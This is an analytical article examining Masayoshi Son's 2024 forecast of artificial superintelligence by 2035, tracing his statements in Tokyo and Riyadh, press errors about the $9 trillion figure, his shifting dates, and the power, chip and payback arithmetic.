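# Masayoshi Son's October 2024 forecast of artificial superintelligence by 2035 and what it would cost

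## What Son said in October 2024, and where he said it

Masayoshi Son is the founder, chairman and chief executive of SoftBank Group, a Tokyo investment company. In October 2024 he forecast that artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he defines as AI 10,000 times smarter than a human brain, would exist within about ten years. He estimated that it would require 400 gigawatts (GW, or billion watts) of data-center power, 200 million chips and $9 trillion.

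Son's forecast comes from two appearances in October 2024, though people often quote it as a single statement. On 3 October, in his keynote at SoftBank World, an annual event in Tokyo for business customers, he predicted human-level AI in two to three years and described AI agents that run a household. On 29 October, Richard Quest of CNN interviewed him at the Future Investment Initiative, an investment conference in Riyadh. There he gave the year 2035 for superintelligence and estimated the gigawatts of power, the chips and the trillions of dollars it would require. He used the multiple of 10,000 and the ten-year horizon in both appearances.

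### Son and his interests

SoftBank began in 1981 as a distributor of packaged PC software and has changed its main business several times since. Son's most famous success is the $20 million he invested in the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba in 2000, which has made billions for SoftBank, according to Newsio's *SoftBank founder Son makes his biggest bet* (2025). His most famous failures, including the office-rental company WeWork, came out of the Vision Funds, the giant venture funds he began launching in 2017. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund put $45 billion into the first. According to SoftBank Group's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024), the Japanese transcript of its June 2024 shareholder meeting, the first fund had gained $16.7 billion over its life by the end of March 2024 and the second had lost $19.3 billion. Three months later, the funds were down $2.4 billion in total, according to Reuters'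 *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035*.

Arm, the British company whose processor designs are in nearly every smartphone, rescued the balance. SoftBank bought it in 2016 for ¥3.3 trillion, at a premium of about 40% that critics thought absurd, and listed it again in September 2023. Arm's shares then rose sharply. SoftBank's net asset value (its holdings minus its net debt) went from ¥14 trillion to ¥34 trillion in about a year, and Son told shareholders that the reason, in one word, was Arm. SoftBank still owned about 90% of the company in October 2024, and Arm was planning its own AI chips for 2025, as Business Insider's *Nvidia stock is undervalued* (2024) reported.

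SoftBank was also putting $500 million into OpenAI that month, in a funding round that valued the maker of ChatGPT at $157 billion. Earlier in the year, Bloomberg had reported that Son planned to put $100 billion into AI chips. So when he told the Riyadh audience that the world would spend trillions on such chips, he was describing a future in which his own holdings would do extremely well. The audience also included people whose capital he had used before. His financial interest doesn't make the forecast wrong, and one could fairly say that he was backing his opinion with money.

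### What he means by AGI and ASI

Son had already told shareholders on 21 June 2024 that SoftBank's mission was the "evolution of humanity" and that it would achieve this by bringing about ASI. He said that he was born for this purpose, and that he had settled on it on 11 June 2023 but kept it from the public for a year while he worked out whether SoftBank could do it. Reuters' *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions* (2024) quoted him calling everything the group had done until then "a warm up for my great dream".

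Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as a human across most tasks. Son has used the term inconsistently. In June he said AGI could range from the equal of a human, which he called ordinary, to ten times smarter, which he called genius. In Riyadh he said that AGI matches the human brain. He finds it an uninspiring goal under either definition because, as he told shareholders, a machine within the human range would give society no reason to change how it works.

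*Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (Son, 2024) describes ASI as growing out of a network of AGI models that stimulate one another and so speed up their own evolution. At the meeting, Son compared the linked AGIs to nerve cells in a brain. He added that by ASI he meant something 10,000 times smarter than any genius, not the combined ability of 10,000 people.

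According to SoftBank Group's transcript, Son told shareholders that he had decided on the figure of 10,000 times himself, that he believed nobody else had named a multiple, and that 100 would do just as well, since a human would be hopelessly outmatched in either case. The figure is therefore not the result of a calculation.

### Tokyo, 3 October

The most detailed news account of the keynote is Bloomberg's *SoftBank's Son Sees AI Running Households in a Few Years*. It reported that Son now expected AGI within two to three years, down from the three to five years he had predicted in June.

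The report doesn't mention ASI, but other accounts of the same speech do. A post on StartupTalky, written in SoftBank's own voice, quotes him as firmly believing that ASI "10,000 times greater than human intellect" would arrive "within the next 10 years". Hemmadi (2024), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says human-level AI is a few years away*, summarized coverage by the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg in similar terms, saying that Son expected AI to significantly outperform humans within a decade. Read strictly, the Tokyo forecast means by October 2034, slightly earlier than the "by 2035" he gave in Riyadh. The difference is minor, since Son talks in round numbers and AI News (2024) had already attached the year 2035 to his June speech, in which he spoke of "around ten years".

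Much of the keynote was about what AI could already do. Son praised o1, a model OpenAI had just released that works through a problem in steps before answering. He said he had tried to stump it by asking how to build up his savings account to ¥100 million (about $680,000) and how to extend the range of an electric car's battery, and that it gave good answers within 45 seconds. Son judged the answers himself, and he did not mention in the speech that he was about to invest in OpenAI.

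He also said why he expected machines to overtake people. The human brain has some 100 trillion synaptic connections, a number that he said would not change in 1,000 years, while the parameters of AI models (the adjustable numbers set by training, which he treats as the equivalent of synapses) were growing "at a furious pace". He predicted that AI agents would watch over a family's health and call the doctor when necessary, shop for groceries, make reservations, pick investments and tutor the children. They would have to negotiate with other agents, for instance over the price of a service or to have the bath full and at the right temperature at the right time. The agents' greatest reward, he said, would be their owner's happiness. All this would require more connectivity and more chips using Arm's technology, both of which SoftBank sells.

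Readers may associate this keynote with two remarks from other speeches. Son compared people who resist AI to goldfish at the previous year's SoftBank World, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*. Junichi Miyakawa, who runs the group's Japanese telecom company, SoftBank Corp., gave a separate keynote at the 2024 event. He said that AGI with ten times human intelligence might come within a few years and ASI within ten years, according to SoftBank (2024). His "ten times" is the top of Son's June range, so the two men's remarks are easy to confuse.

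Bloomberg's account of Son's remarks in Tokyo includes neither a cost estimate for ASI nor an animal comparison. A financial news agency would probably have reported a $9 trillion estimate, so the omission is some evidence, though not proof, that he didn't give one there. SoftBank Group's *Masayoshi Son's Keynote in SoftBank World 2024* (2024), the official webcast page, has no transcript, so confirming this would require checking the recording.

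### Riyadh, 29 October

The second talk, an interview, took place on Tuesday 29 October. Reuters and Bloomberg's *Softbank's Son Says Nvidia Is Undervalued as Super AI Looms* (2024) both give the day as Tuesday, and Semafor's *SoftBank's Son gives a cryptic update on Saudi robot factory* (2024) was online that morning, New York time. Business Insider placed the interview on a Monday, and Wallstreetcn's *Masayoshi Son* (2024), which includes a transcript, placed it on Wednesday 30 October.

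The best single source for Son's remarks is the organizer's own account, in FII Institute's *FII8 Executive Report* (2024), which quotes him in English, the language of the interview, and includes all the main numbers. Son said ASI is "coming in 2035, in 10 years". He said it will take 200 million chips and 400 GW of AI data-center power, which he called "bigger than the total US electricity supply". He also said generative AI will require $9 trillion in cumulative capital expenditure, the total spent over the years on lasting assets such as chips and buildings. Business Insider quoted his widely repeated line, "$9 trillion is not too big, maybe too small." Vulcan Post, a business site, reported that he called the sum "small money".

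The Wallstreetcn transcript shows the order of the conversation. Son gave the year 2035 near the start, when Quest asked him how AGI differs from ASI. They then discussed regulation, Son's own funds, Arm and robots, and the dot-com crash, in which Son said he had lost 99% of his company's value. Quest next asked whether Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was overvalued at more than $3 trillion. Son said it was undervalued because "the future is much bigger", and he cited the gigawatts, the chips and the $9 trillion to support that answer. He then argued that the spending would pay for itself even if AI took over only 5% of the economy.

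Son gave the figures as an estimate of how large the market for AI hardware would become. He linked them to ASI, but did not present them as the budget of a project to deliver it in 2035. The $9 trillion is spending by the whole industry, and SoftBank's share would be a small part of it. Headlines that combined the date with the cost made the forecast sound more like a worked-out plan than it was.

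The transcript is much weaker as a record of his words. Wallstreetcn describes it as a translation, "slightly edited", and it seems to have gone from English into Chinese and back. At one point Son is saving money so that he can "let Max move forward boldly". The name Max is an error, and FII Institute has the original wording, "so I can make the next big move". The transcript is also missing passages. Techzine's *Nine trillion dollar investment in 'Super-AI' isn't that much, says SoftBank CEO* describes an exchange, absent from the transcript, in which Son expects four companies to take most of the profits and says that "of course" he wants SoftBank to be one of them. The transcript also lacks the remarks on a Saudi robot factory that Semafor reported, though he may have made those in another session.

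Some reporters also muddled what Son said about AGI and ASI. Techzine accused him of quietly pushing AGI back to 2035, which was his date for ASI. TelecomTalk's *Expect Artificial Super Intelligence by 2035, Says SoftBank CEO* mistook his definition of AGI for a claim that human-level AI was already available.

### Nine trillion, or some other number

The press reported at least five versions of the cost figure. Reuters printed "$900 trillion", and The Edge Malaysia reprinted the story with a conversion to 3.9 quadrillion ringgit. Zhitong's *SoftBank's Son Masayoshi* (2024) gave "up to $90 trillion". The headline over the Wallstreetcn transcript gave $900 billion, while the text beneath it gave $9 trillion. Several outlets, including Reuters and Bloomberg, reported that ASI would need "hundreds of billions" of dollars.

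The correct figure is $9 trillion, which appears in the organizer's account, Business Insider, Vulcan Post and the body of the transcript. The arithmetic also supports it. Divided among 200 million chips, $9 trillion is $45,000 a chip, including the data centers, and Vulcan Post puts the price of an Nvidia AI card at the time at $30,000 to $40,000. The other versions work out to $4.5 million a chip for $900 trillion, $450,000 for $90 trillion and $4,500 for $900 billion, none of which is close to what such hardware cost. Mistakes in converting large numbers would explain all three.

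Son did say "hundreds of billions", or something very like it. In the transcript, the phrase comes up well before the $9 trillion, when Quest asks how to stop people from building a dangerous AI and Son replies that bad actors could not raise that much money. Asia Business Outlook, which paraphrased the interview in English, has it in the same place. The transcript also has the phrase for the sum that Son is saving for his own next move, but this looks like an error, because both Asia Business Outlook and *NVIDIA is 'undervalued' amid artificial super intelligence race* (2024), an Investing.com report from the day of the interview, have "tens of billions" there.

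Reuters and Bloomberg thus reported a remark about what one would-be builder could not afford as if it were about the total cost of ASI. Bloomberg left out the $9 trillion. Reuters printed "hundreds of billions" and "$900 trillion" in the same short article without commenting on the gap, which is at least 900-fold. Even with $900 trillion corrected to $9 trillion, the two amounts differ by a factor of ten or more. They are consistent if the smaller is the cost to a single developer and the larger is everyone's spending on chips and data centers over a decade. That is the most natural reading of the conversation, but Son does not explain how the two amounts fit together in any of the published versions.

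## What "10,000 times smarter" means, and how to score the date

Son chose the figure of 10,000 himself, but he has also defended it with biology, comparing the human brain with a goldfish's and the brain's synapses with the parameters of AI models. Both comparisons are easy to check with arithmetic, and they support much less than he concludes from them.

### The goldfish

The goldfish began as Son's insult of October 2023 to people who resist AI, and he attached no number to it then. (According to Taylor, he also said that such people would come to look like apes next to everyone else, so the zoology was fairly loose.)

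On 5 December 2025, Son told South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, that a human brain and a goldfish's differ by a factor of 10,000 and that with ASI "we become fish", according to SpaceDaily's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025). Neither Bloomberg's report from Tokyo nor Techzine's from Riyadh includes the comparison, so there is no good reason to use it to interpret the October 2024 forecast.

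Son didn't say in Seoul what he was counting. If it was neurons, a ratio of 10,000 is about right for a small fish. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, and a ten-thousandth of that is 8.6 million. Hinsch and Zupanc (2007) estimated that the brain of an adult zebrafish, which is a few centimetres long, has roughly 10 million cells, some of which are not neurons. A goldfish grows much larger and has a bigger brain, so it probably has more neurons. The human-to-goldfish ratio is therefore probably below 10,000, though Son's figure is reasonable for a remark in conversation.

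The first problem with Son's reasoning is that it treats the number of neurons as a measure of intelligence. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. On Son's reasoning, elephants should be three times as smart as people. Nearly all of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which mostly helps to control movement, and the elephant's cerebral cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons against a human's 16 billion. That probably explains a good deal about elephants, but counting only cortical neurons can't give Son his 10,000-to-1 ratio between humans and goldfish, because fish have no cerebral cortex of the mammalian kind.

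Even a count that ranked every species correctly by intelligence would not show how many times smarter one is than another. Humans can do algebra and goldfish can't, but nobody has a way to decide whether that makes a human 50, 10,000 or a billion times as smart.

### Synapses and parameters

In October 2024 Son compared synapses with parameters instead, and called the one "the equivalent" of the other.

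Taken literally, that gives a target of 10^18 (a billion billion) synapses, or 10,000 brains with 100 trillion each. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest models of 2024 whose parameters anyone can download, had 405 billion parameters, about 1/250 of the number of synapses in a brain. To reach 10^18, models would have to become 2.5 million times as large. That is about 21 doublings, or one every six and a half months until the end of 2035.

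But Son's own evidence contradicts the idea that a parameter is equivalent to a synapse. He was impressed by what OpenAI's o1 could do in 45 seconds, yet if the two were equivalent, a model close to Llama's size should have been far stupider than a person. Parameter counts don't even rank AI models reliably. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on more than four times as much text as an earlier 280-billion-parameter model. The two used about the same amount of computing, and the smaller one did better on nearly every test.

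Performance also does not grow in proportion to size. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, as long as data and computing power are not in short supply. On that curve, a model with 10,000 times as many parameters has about half the loss, because 10,000^0.076 is about 2. That might matter a great deal in practice, since small drops in loss have brought large gains in ability, but there is no formula for converting it into "times smarter".

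Only the qualitative part of Son's argument holds up. Biology keeps the human brain at roughly its present size, while engineers can keep enlarging and improving machines, so if machines get close to the human level, they will probably not stop there. That is a reasonable argument for expecting ASI eventually, but it doesn't support the 10,000 figure or the 2035 date.

### Ten thousand times what?

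Son has also changed what he multiplies. Fortune reported that in February 2017 he told the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that a computer would have 1,000 times the IQ of the average human within 30 years. IQ can't be multiplied this way. The scale sets the average at 100 and each standard deviation at 15 points, so a score shows where someone stands among other people. It has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not 40% smarter than one with an IQ of 100.

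In October 2023, according to a Reuters report carried by CNN, Son said that AGI would be ten times as intelligent as all humans combined and that ASI would surpass human intelligence by a factor of 10,000. Eight months later he described AGI as one to ten times as smart as a single human, and ASI as 10,000 times as smart as any genius. In Riyadh he used "the human brain" as the comparison.

Son's multiples can't all be on one scale. If intelligence adds up across people, as the phrase "sum total" implies, ten times the total for eight billion people is 80 billion human units. The AGI he described in 2023 would then be eight million times as smart as the ASI he described in 2024, which is 10,000 units. Son surely doesn't believe that, and it is kinder to him and more accurate to read the multiples as emphasis.

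According to SoftBank Group, Son told the June 2024 shareholder meeting that self-driving cars would be worth having if they cut accidents to a ten-thousandth. This is the one place where he ties his 10,000 to something measurable. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.19 million people a year die on the roads, and a ten-thousandth of that is 119, a figure anyone could check. At the same meeting he said that 10,000-fold intelligence might have saved his father, who had died of cancer the year before, and that it might deflect a meteorite or prevent an ice age. Most of these are events that will either happen or not.

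The philosopher Nick Bostrom avoided the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014) by leaving out the number. He defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". People could still argue about "greatly" and "virtually all", but they would be arguing about performance, which they can observe. Son seems to be moving in the same direction. *CEO Message* (Son, 2026), his letter to investors of 24 June, describes ASI as AI that will "far surpass human intelligence" and gives no multiple. It also adds the condition that ASI be "guided by wisdom", which will be even harder to score than a multiple of 10,000.

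### The dates

Son has only moved his AGI date earlier. He had brought it forward less than four weeks before Techzine, confusing AGI with ASI, reported a delay to 2035. By February 2025 he was saying that AGI would come much sooner than two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents* (2025).

The big change to the ASI date came in June 2026, when Son told CNBC that ASI was coming "in the next two years" (Quartz, 2026). *超级智能”两年内到来* (凤凰网科技, 2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, dates the interview to Monday, 1 June. Three weeks later, at SoftBank's annual meeting, Son's horizon was "the next decade" again, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). This is a third-party summary, not a transcript, so it deserves less weight than the interview.

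| When | AGI | ASI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | no date | within 30 years (by 2047), 1,000 times the average IQ; Son did not yet call it ASI | Fortune |
| October 2023 | within 10 years (by 2033), 10 times all human intelligence | in 20 years (2043), 10,000 times human intelligence | CNN |
| 21 June 2024 | in 3 to 5 years (2027 to 2029), 1 to 10 times a human | in around 10 years (about 2034), 10,000 times any genius | SoftBank Group |
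| 3 October 2024, Tokyo | in 2 to 3 years (2026 to 2027) | within 10 years (by 2034), 10,000 times human intellect | Bloomberg for AGI, StartupTalky for ASI |
| 29 October 2024, Riyadh | no date | 2035, 10,000 times the human brain | FII Institute, Techzine |
| February 2025 | "much sooner" than 2 years (before February 2027) | no date | Axios |
| 1 June 2026 | no date | within 2 years (by mid-2028), "exponentially smarter than all of us" | Quartz |
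| 24 June 2026 | no date | in the next decade (by 2036), no multiple | Quartr |

Son's forecast for AGI moved closer between 2023 and 2024 partly because he lowered the bar from ten times smarter than all of humanity to as smart as one ordinary human. That doesn't explain the change for ASI, where the multiple stayed at 10,000 but the predicted wait fell from twenty years to ten within eight months. To his credit, shortening the forecast was a sensible response to AI's enormous improvement between 2017 and 2026. A forecaster whose predicted event is always twenty years away has a much worse problem.

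Son told CNBC, as Quartz reported, that the ten-year figure had been deliberately cautious and that he had privately expected ASI in four years. According to 凤凰网科技, he had held back because people get shocked. Four years from October 2024 is 2028, and so is two years from June 2026. On this account, the latest change wasn't a response to progress, because he only made public a forecast he already held.

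Son may privately have expected ASI in four years. He had said something similar about AGI in June 2024, when he told shareholders that his public date, within ten years, was modest and that he really expected it sooner. But later in that speech, according to SoftBank Group's transcript, he said he believed from the bottom of his heart that ASI would come in around ten years, which is an odd thing to say if his private estimate was four. A four-year estimate also fits badly with the AGI date he gave in the speech, because it would put ASI in the middle of his window for AGI, which he said had to come first.

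Nobody should score the private forecast. A forecast earns credit because the forecaster committed to it before the evidence came in, and Son disclosed this one in mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of the code at a leading laboratory and a short wait looked far more plausible than it had in 2024. If he can add an earlier date afterwards, he can claim foresight whether ASI arrives in 2028, by citing the private forecast, or in 2034, by citing the public one. In his letter to investors, he gives an even wider window, writing of "bringing ASI to life in my 70s". Son was born in August 1957, so his seventies run from August 2027 to August 2037, which covers every ASI date he has given since the start of 2024.

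The fair method is to score each public statement against its own deadline. The Tokyo forecast expires on 3 October 2034, the Riyadh forecast at the end of 2035 and the CNBC forecast around 1 June 2028. If ASI arrives in 2033, Son's two 2024 forecasts will be right and his 2026 CNBC forecast will be wrong. If it arrives in early 2028, all three will be right, although "coming in 2035" will look like a poor point estimate. Finer scoring is impossible because Son never gives probabilities, which the usual tool, the Brier score, requires. It squares the difference between the probability a forecaster stated and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not).

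The AGI deadline comes first. Under the February 2025 forecast, AGI should exist well before February 2027, which is two months away.

### What would count as arrival

Scoring the forecast requires a test for ASI, and Son's remarks suggest several that conflict. In 2023 he expected AI to produce advances worthy of a Nobel Prize. In Seoul, when Lee asked whether ASI could win the prize for literature, Son said "I think it will". But people win Nobel Prizes every year, and on Son's June 2024 scale a prize would be the work of a genius, which is at the top of AGI and below ASI.

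Son gave CNBC a more useful criterion. He said engineers at OpenAI had told him that a model was designing a future model, and that engineers would soon no longer be smart enough to do that job themselves. Once each model generates the next, he said, "That's a superintelligence." This defines superintelligence by a process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. OpenAI would not comment on unreleased models. It had said in February that GPT-5.3-Codex was its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself", meaning that early versions had debugged the training, managed the deployment and diagnosed test results. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, but that it had not reached the point where a model designs and develops its successor without people.

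Son made a much smaller claim in the same interview. He expected AI to be smarter than humans in 70% to 80% of subjects within a few years, according to IT之家's *软银孙正义：OpenAI正用AI设计AI模型，ASI未来2年到来* (2026). Griffin's *AI is designing OpenAI s next AI model* (2026) adds that in those subjects it "may be 10 times smarter than average people". That figure appears only in Griffin's account, a blog post by a futurist speaker, so it needs some caution. If Son did say it, he expects by about 2028 a thousandth of his 10,000 multiple, measured against average people instead of geniuses, with humans still unsurpassed in a fifth or more of all subjects. In his 2024 terms, that is not quite AGI, let alone ASI. The two-year forecast may therefore be for something easier than the ten-year one, rather than for the same thing sooner.

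Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the German newspaper Die Welt that AI would start to feel like superintelligence if it made "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own" (Fortune, 2025). This test needs neither a ratio nor a list of subjects. Altman thought such AI would become very plausible within another couple of years.

No one can prove that humans *cannot* make a given discovery, so a judge would have to accept evidence that they tried for a long time and failed. AI could also pass Altman's test in one field and fail it in all the others, which would leave it well short of Bostrom's standard of "virtually all domains".

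Under Son's criterion, superintelligence had not arrived by June 2026, at least at Anthropic, though OpenAI and Anthropic both thought it was getting closer. A paper that OpenAI published that month found "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems, and Anthropic warned that the full version "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", according to Quartz. Both companies know more about their own products than outsiders do, but they also gain if investors believe that the next model will be extraordinary.

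The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how close either company is, because a model can write nearly all of it while people still decide what to build and which experiments to run. A better test would be to give a model a research problem that people have solved but not yet published, and see whether it finds an equally good method without their help. Even a model that passed would only match the people who designed the original method.

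## Checking the power, the chips, the $9 trillion and the payback

In Riyadh, Son gave totals of 400 GW of power, 200 million chips and $9 trillion without showing how he got them. They work out to 2 kilowatts (kW) a chip and $22.5 billion a gigawatt. The power per chip is about right for real hardware, but the cost per gigawatt is roughly half of what an AI data center costs now.

### Power per chip

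Nvidia rates the H100, its leading AI chip when Son spoke, at up to 700 watts. A data center also has to power the rest of each server, the networking and the cooling, so the research group Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5, which gives 1.75 kW for an H100. For newer hardware, Techflie (2025), a blog, reports an estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen of more than a million dies (single pieces of silicon) per gigawatt. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have two dies each, so each chip would need a little under 2 kW, almost exactly Son's figure.

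His ratio of power to chips is also close to that of the chips that already exist. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the computing capacity of the world's stock as equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. Son's 400 GW and 200 million chips are each about 13 times those figures.

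But chips keep improving, so the same number of chips can provide very different amounts of computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware rises by roughly 40% a year. From 2024 to 2035 that compounds to a factor of 40, so 10 GW of 2035 hardware could do the work of 400 GW of 2024 hardware. If Son meant 200 million chips like the H100, the world could have that much computing by about 2030, on less than 100 GW, even if installed power grew by only 30% a year. If he meant 200 million 2035 chips, he was forecasting roughly 40 times as much computing. He didn't say which he meant. He was estimating how many chips Nvidia would sell, and the difference matters much less for that than for estimating what ASI requires.

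### The American grid

Son said that 400 GW was more than the total US electricity supply. It isn't, though he was in the right neighbourhood. Running all year, 400 GW would use about 3,500 terawatt-hours (TWh). The US Energy Information Administration puts American consumption in 2024 at about 4,100 TWh, an average load of some 470 GW, so Son's data centers would use about 85% as much as the whole country. Figures in E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* give a rough cross-check: US data centers use 256 TWh, or 6% of the country's electricity, which implies a total near 4,300 TWh. The comparison with generating capacity is worse for him, because American power plants could produce about 1,200 GW if they all ran at once. (Techzine compared the 400 GW with annual US power production, which sets a rate against an amount.)

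Data centers don't run at full power all year. Epoch AI's cost model assumes an average utilization of 71%, and at that rate 400 GW would use about 2,500 TWh a year. That is still more than four times the 565 TWh that all the world's data centers, for AI and everything else, will use in 2026, according to a Gartner forecast reported by Tom's Hardware.

### Cost per gigawatt

At 2024 prices for Nvidia cards, Son's figure of $45,000 per chip left only $5,000 to $15,000 for the building, networking, cooling and power supply.

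Later estimates are all higher. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion up front for a typical 1 GW site, plus $0.9 billion a year to run it. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimates up to $47 billion per gigawatt with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Stargate, the data-center project that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced in January 2025, has a budget of $500 billion and, Quartz reported, a target of 10 GW, which works out to $50 billion per gigawatt. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion and will "soon" cost $80 billion to $100 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Nvidia sells much of the equipment included in those figures, so Huang has an interest in customers accepting them.

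| Estimate | Cost of 1 GW | Cost of 400 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Son, October 2024 (implied) | $22.5 billion | $9 trillion |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | $38 billion | $15.2 trillion |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin chips | up to $47 billion | up to $18.8 trillion |
| Stargate, as announced | $50 billion | $20 trillion |
| Huang, mid-2026 | $50–60 billion | $20–24 trillion |
| Huang, "soon" | $80–100 billion | $32–40 trillion |

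Epoch AI's model counts only the power that reaches the computing equipment. If Son's 400 GW includes cooling and other overhead, the total cost falls to about $13 trillion, still almost 50% more than his $9 trillion. A gigawatt of newer equipment also does more computing than a gigawatt of older equipment, so the higher price is not simply inflation. But Son made his forecast in gigawatts, and at $50 billion per gigawatt, $9 trillion buys only 180 of the 400 GW.

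### The payback argument

Son argued that the investment would pay even if the pessimists were right. Suppose, he said, that ten years from now ASI has replaced only 5% of the economy and left the other 95% unchanged. Five percent of world GDP is $9 trillion a year. Take about half of that as profit, some $4.5 trillion, and let four companies share most of it. Each then earns about $1 trillion a year, and a total outlay of $9 trillion looks cheap. (Techzine gives the trillion as the profit of the whole industry, but a trillion for each company fits the rest of the sum better.)

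Son made the same case in Miami a few months later. By then he was presenting the 5% as his own minimum, and he put the return at $9 trillion to $18 trillion a year, in a clip played in radio station WBUR's *The most powerful tech mogul you've never heard of*.

If $9 trillion is 5% of world GDP, world GDP is $180 trillion. The International Monetary Fund put it at about $110 trillion for 2024, so it would have to grow by 4.6% a year, including inflation, to reach $180 trillion by 2035. That is only a little optimistic. Growth averaged about 3.3% a year over the previous ten years, and at that pace 5% of world GDP in 2035 would be $7.9 trillion.

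The pessimists are harder to identify. Wallstreetcn's transcript calls them only "the most negative ones". Son may have been thinking of Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had told Bloomberg earlier that month that AI would take over or heavily assist only about 5% of jobs within a decade. His view closely resembles the one Son described, but the identification is a guess.

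*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) shows how a real pessimist reasons, whether or not Son had its author, Acemoglu, in mind. It starts from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work done in the US economy, and assumes that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of all work, which is the "5%". But using AI for a task saves only part of its cost, on average 14.4% by Acemoglu's estimate, and 14.4% of 4.6% is 0.66%. That is his upper estimate for the gain in productivity over the entire decade. Including the extra investment AI brings, he expected it to add roughly 1% to 1.6% to GDP. In a $180 trillion economy, 1% is $1.8 trillion a year, and it goes to everyone, not just to AI companies. The 5% that Son conceded to his harshest critics is therefore several times what a harsh critic would estimate.

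The best reply to Acemoglu is that his inputs describe the AI of 2023. The 20% comes from a study of what language models could do at the time, and the 23% from a study of computer vision. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's result. The formula also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries. And Acemoglu wasn't writing about superintelligence. If ASI existed and were cheap enough to run, 5% would be far too low an estimate of the work it could do.

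But this reply helps Son only if ASI arrives, which he assumes even in his pessimistic case. An investor also needs to know what happens if the world spends the money and gets something short of ASI, such as a very good coding assistant.

Replacing $9 trillion of GDP with ASI wouldn't give AI companies $9 trillion in revenue. GDP counts value added, which is what firms sell minus what they buy from other firms. A firm that pays $100 for a piece of work will switch to AI only if the AI costs less than $100. If several companies offer similar AI, competition will push the price down toward the cost of running it, and customers will keep the difference. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, as profit above the normal return on capital. Two percent of $9 trillion is $180 billion. Son presumably wants there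 to be four companies because, with little competition, they might keep far more.

Chips also wear out or become obsolete, so $9 trillion is not a one-off payment. Epoch AI's model spreads the cost of a site over its working life and adds electricity, staff and a return for investors. This comes to $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, or $3.4 trillion a year for 400 GW. The annual cost rises to $5.2 trillion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $2.8 trillion if it lasts seven.

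This calculation is the most favorable to Son. If AI companies collected $9 trillion a year, they would have $5.6 trillion left after paying for the data centers, so his assumption that half is profit is reasonable before counting the cost of developing the models. They could break even on much less revenue, about 2% of the $180 trillion economy he assumes, or 3% with short-lived chips. The payback depends far more on how much of AI's value the companies can charge for than on the price of the hardware.

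Finally, Son compared ten years of spending with one year of income, without counting the return investors would want while they waited. Suppose they put in $9 trillion in equal parts over ten years, want 10% a year, and receive nothing until the end. They are then owed $14 trillion, which $4.5 trillion a year repays in four years instead of two. If the bill is $20 trillion, they are owed $32 trillion, and repayment takes 13 years, by which time most of the chips are scrap. Investors won't have to wait ten years for their first dollar, since AI companies already have substantial revenue. But Lionel Barber, who wrote a biography of Son, also raised the issue of timing, telling WBUR he thought Son was right about AI's potential but that when the profits would come was a separate question.

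### The build-out by late 2026

Going from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to 400 GW at the end of 2035 requires growth of 30% a year. Recent growth has been much faster. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data centers' power requirements have roughly doubled every year, and that on current trends AI in the US alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade. For comparison, all of American industry averaged 120 GW in 2025.

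Son's 400 GW requires an average of 37 GW of new AI capacity every year for ten years. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports only a little over 23 GW of data-center capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2026, and not all of it is for AI. Still, builders have nine years left to speed up. Ostrovsky expects the electricity to be supplied, because power is cheap next to chips and companies that can afford the chips will pay for the power. Son's 400 GW looks quite achievable and may even prove too low.

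So does his $9 trillion, for a different reason. The four largest builders, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had capital expenditure of $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year. Arnold puts spending by the 14 largest listed operators at a little under $450 billion last year and close to $750 billion this year.

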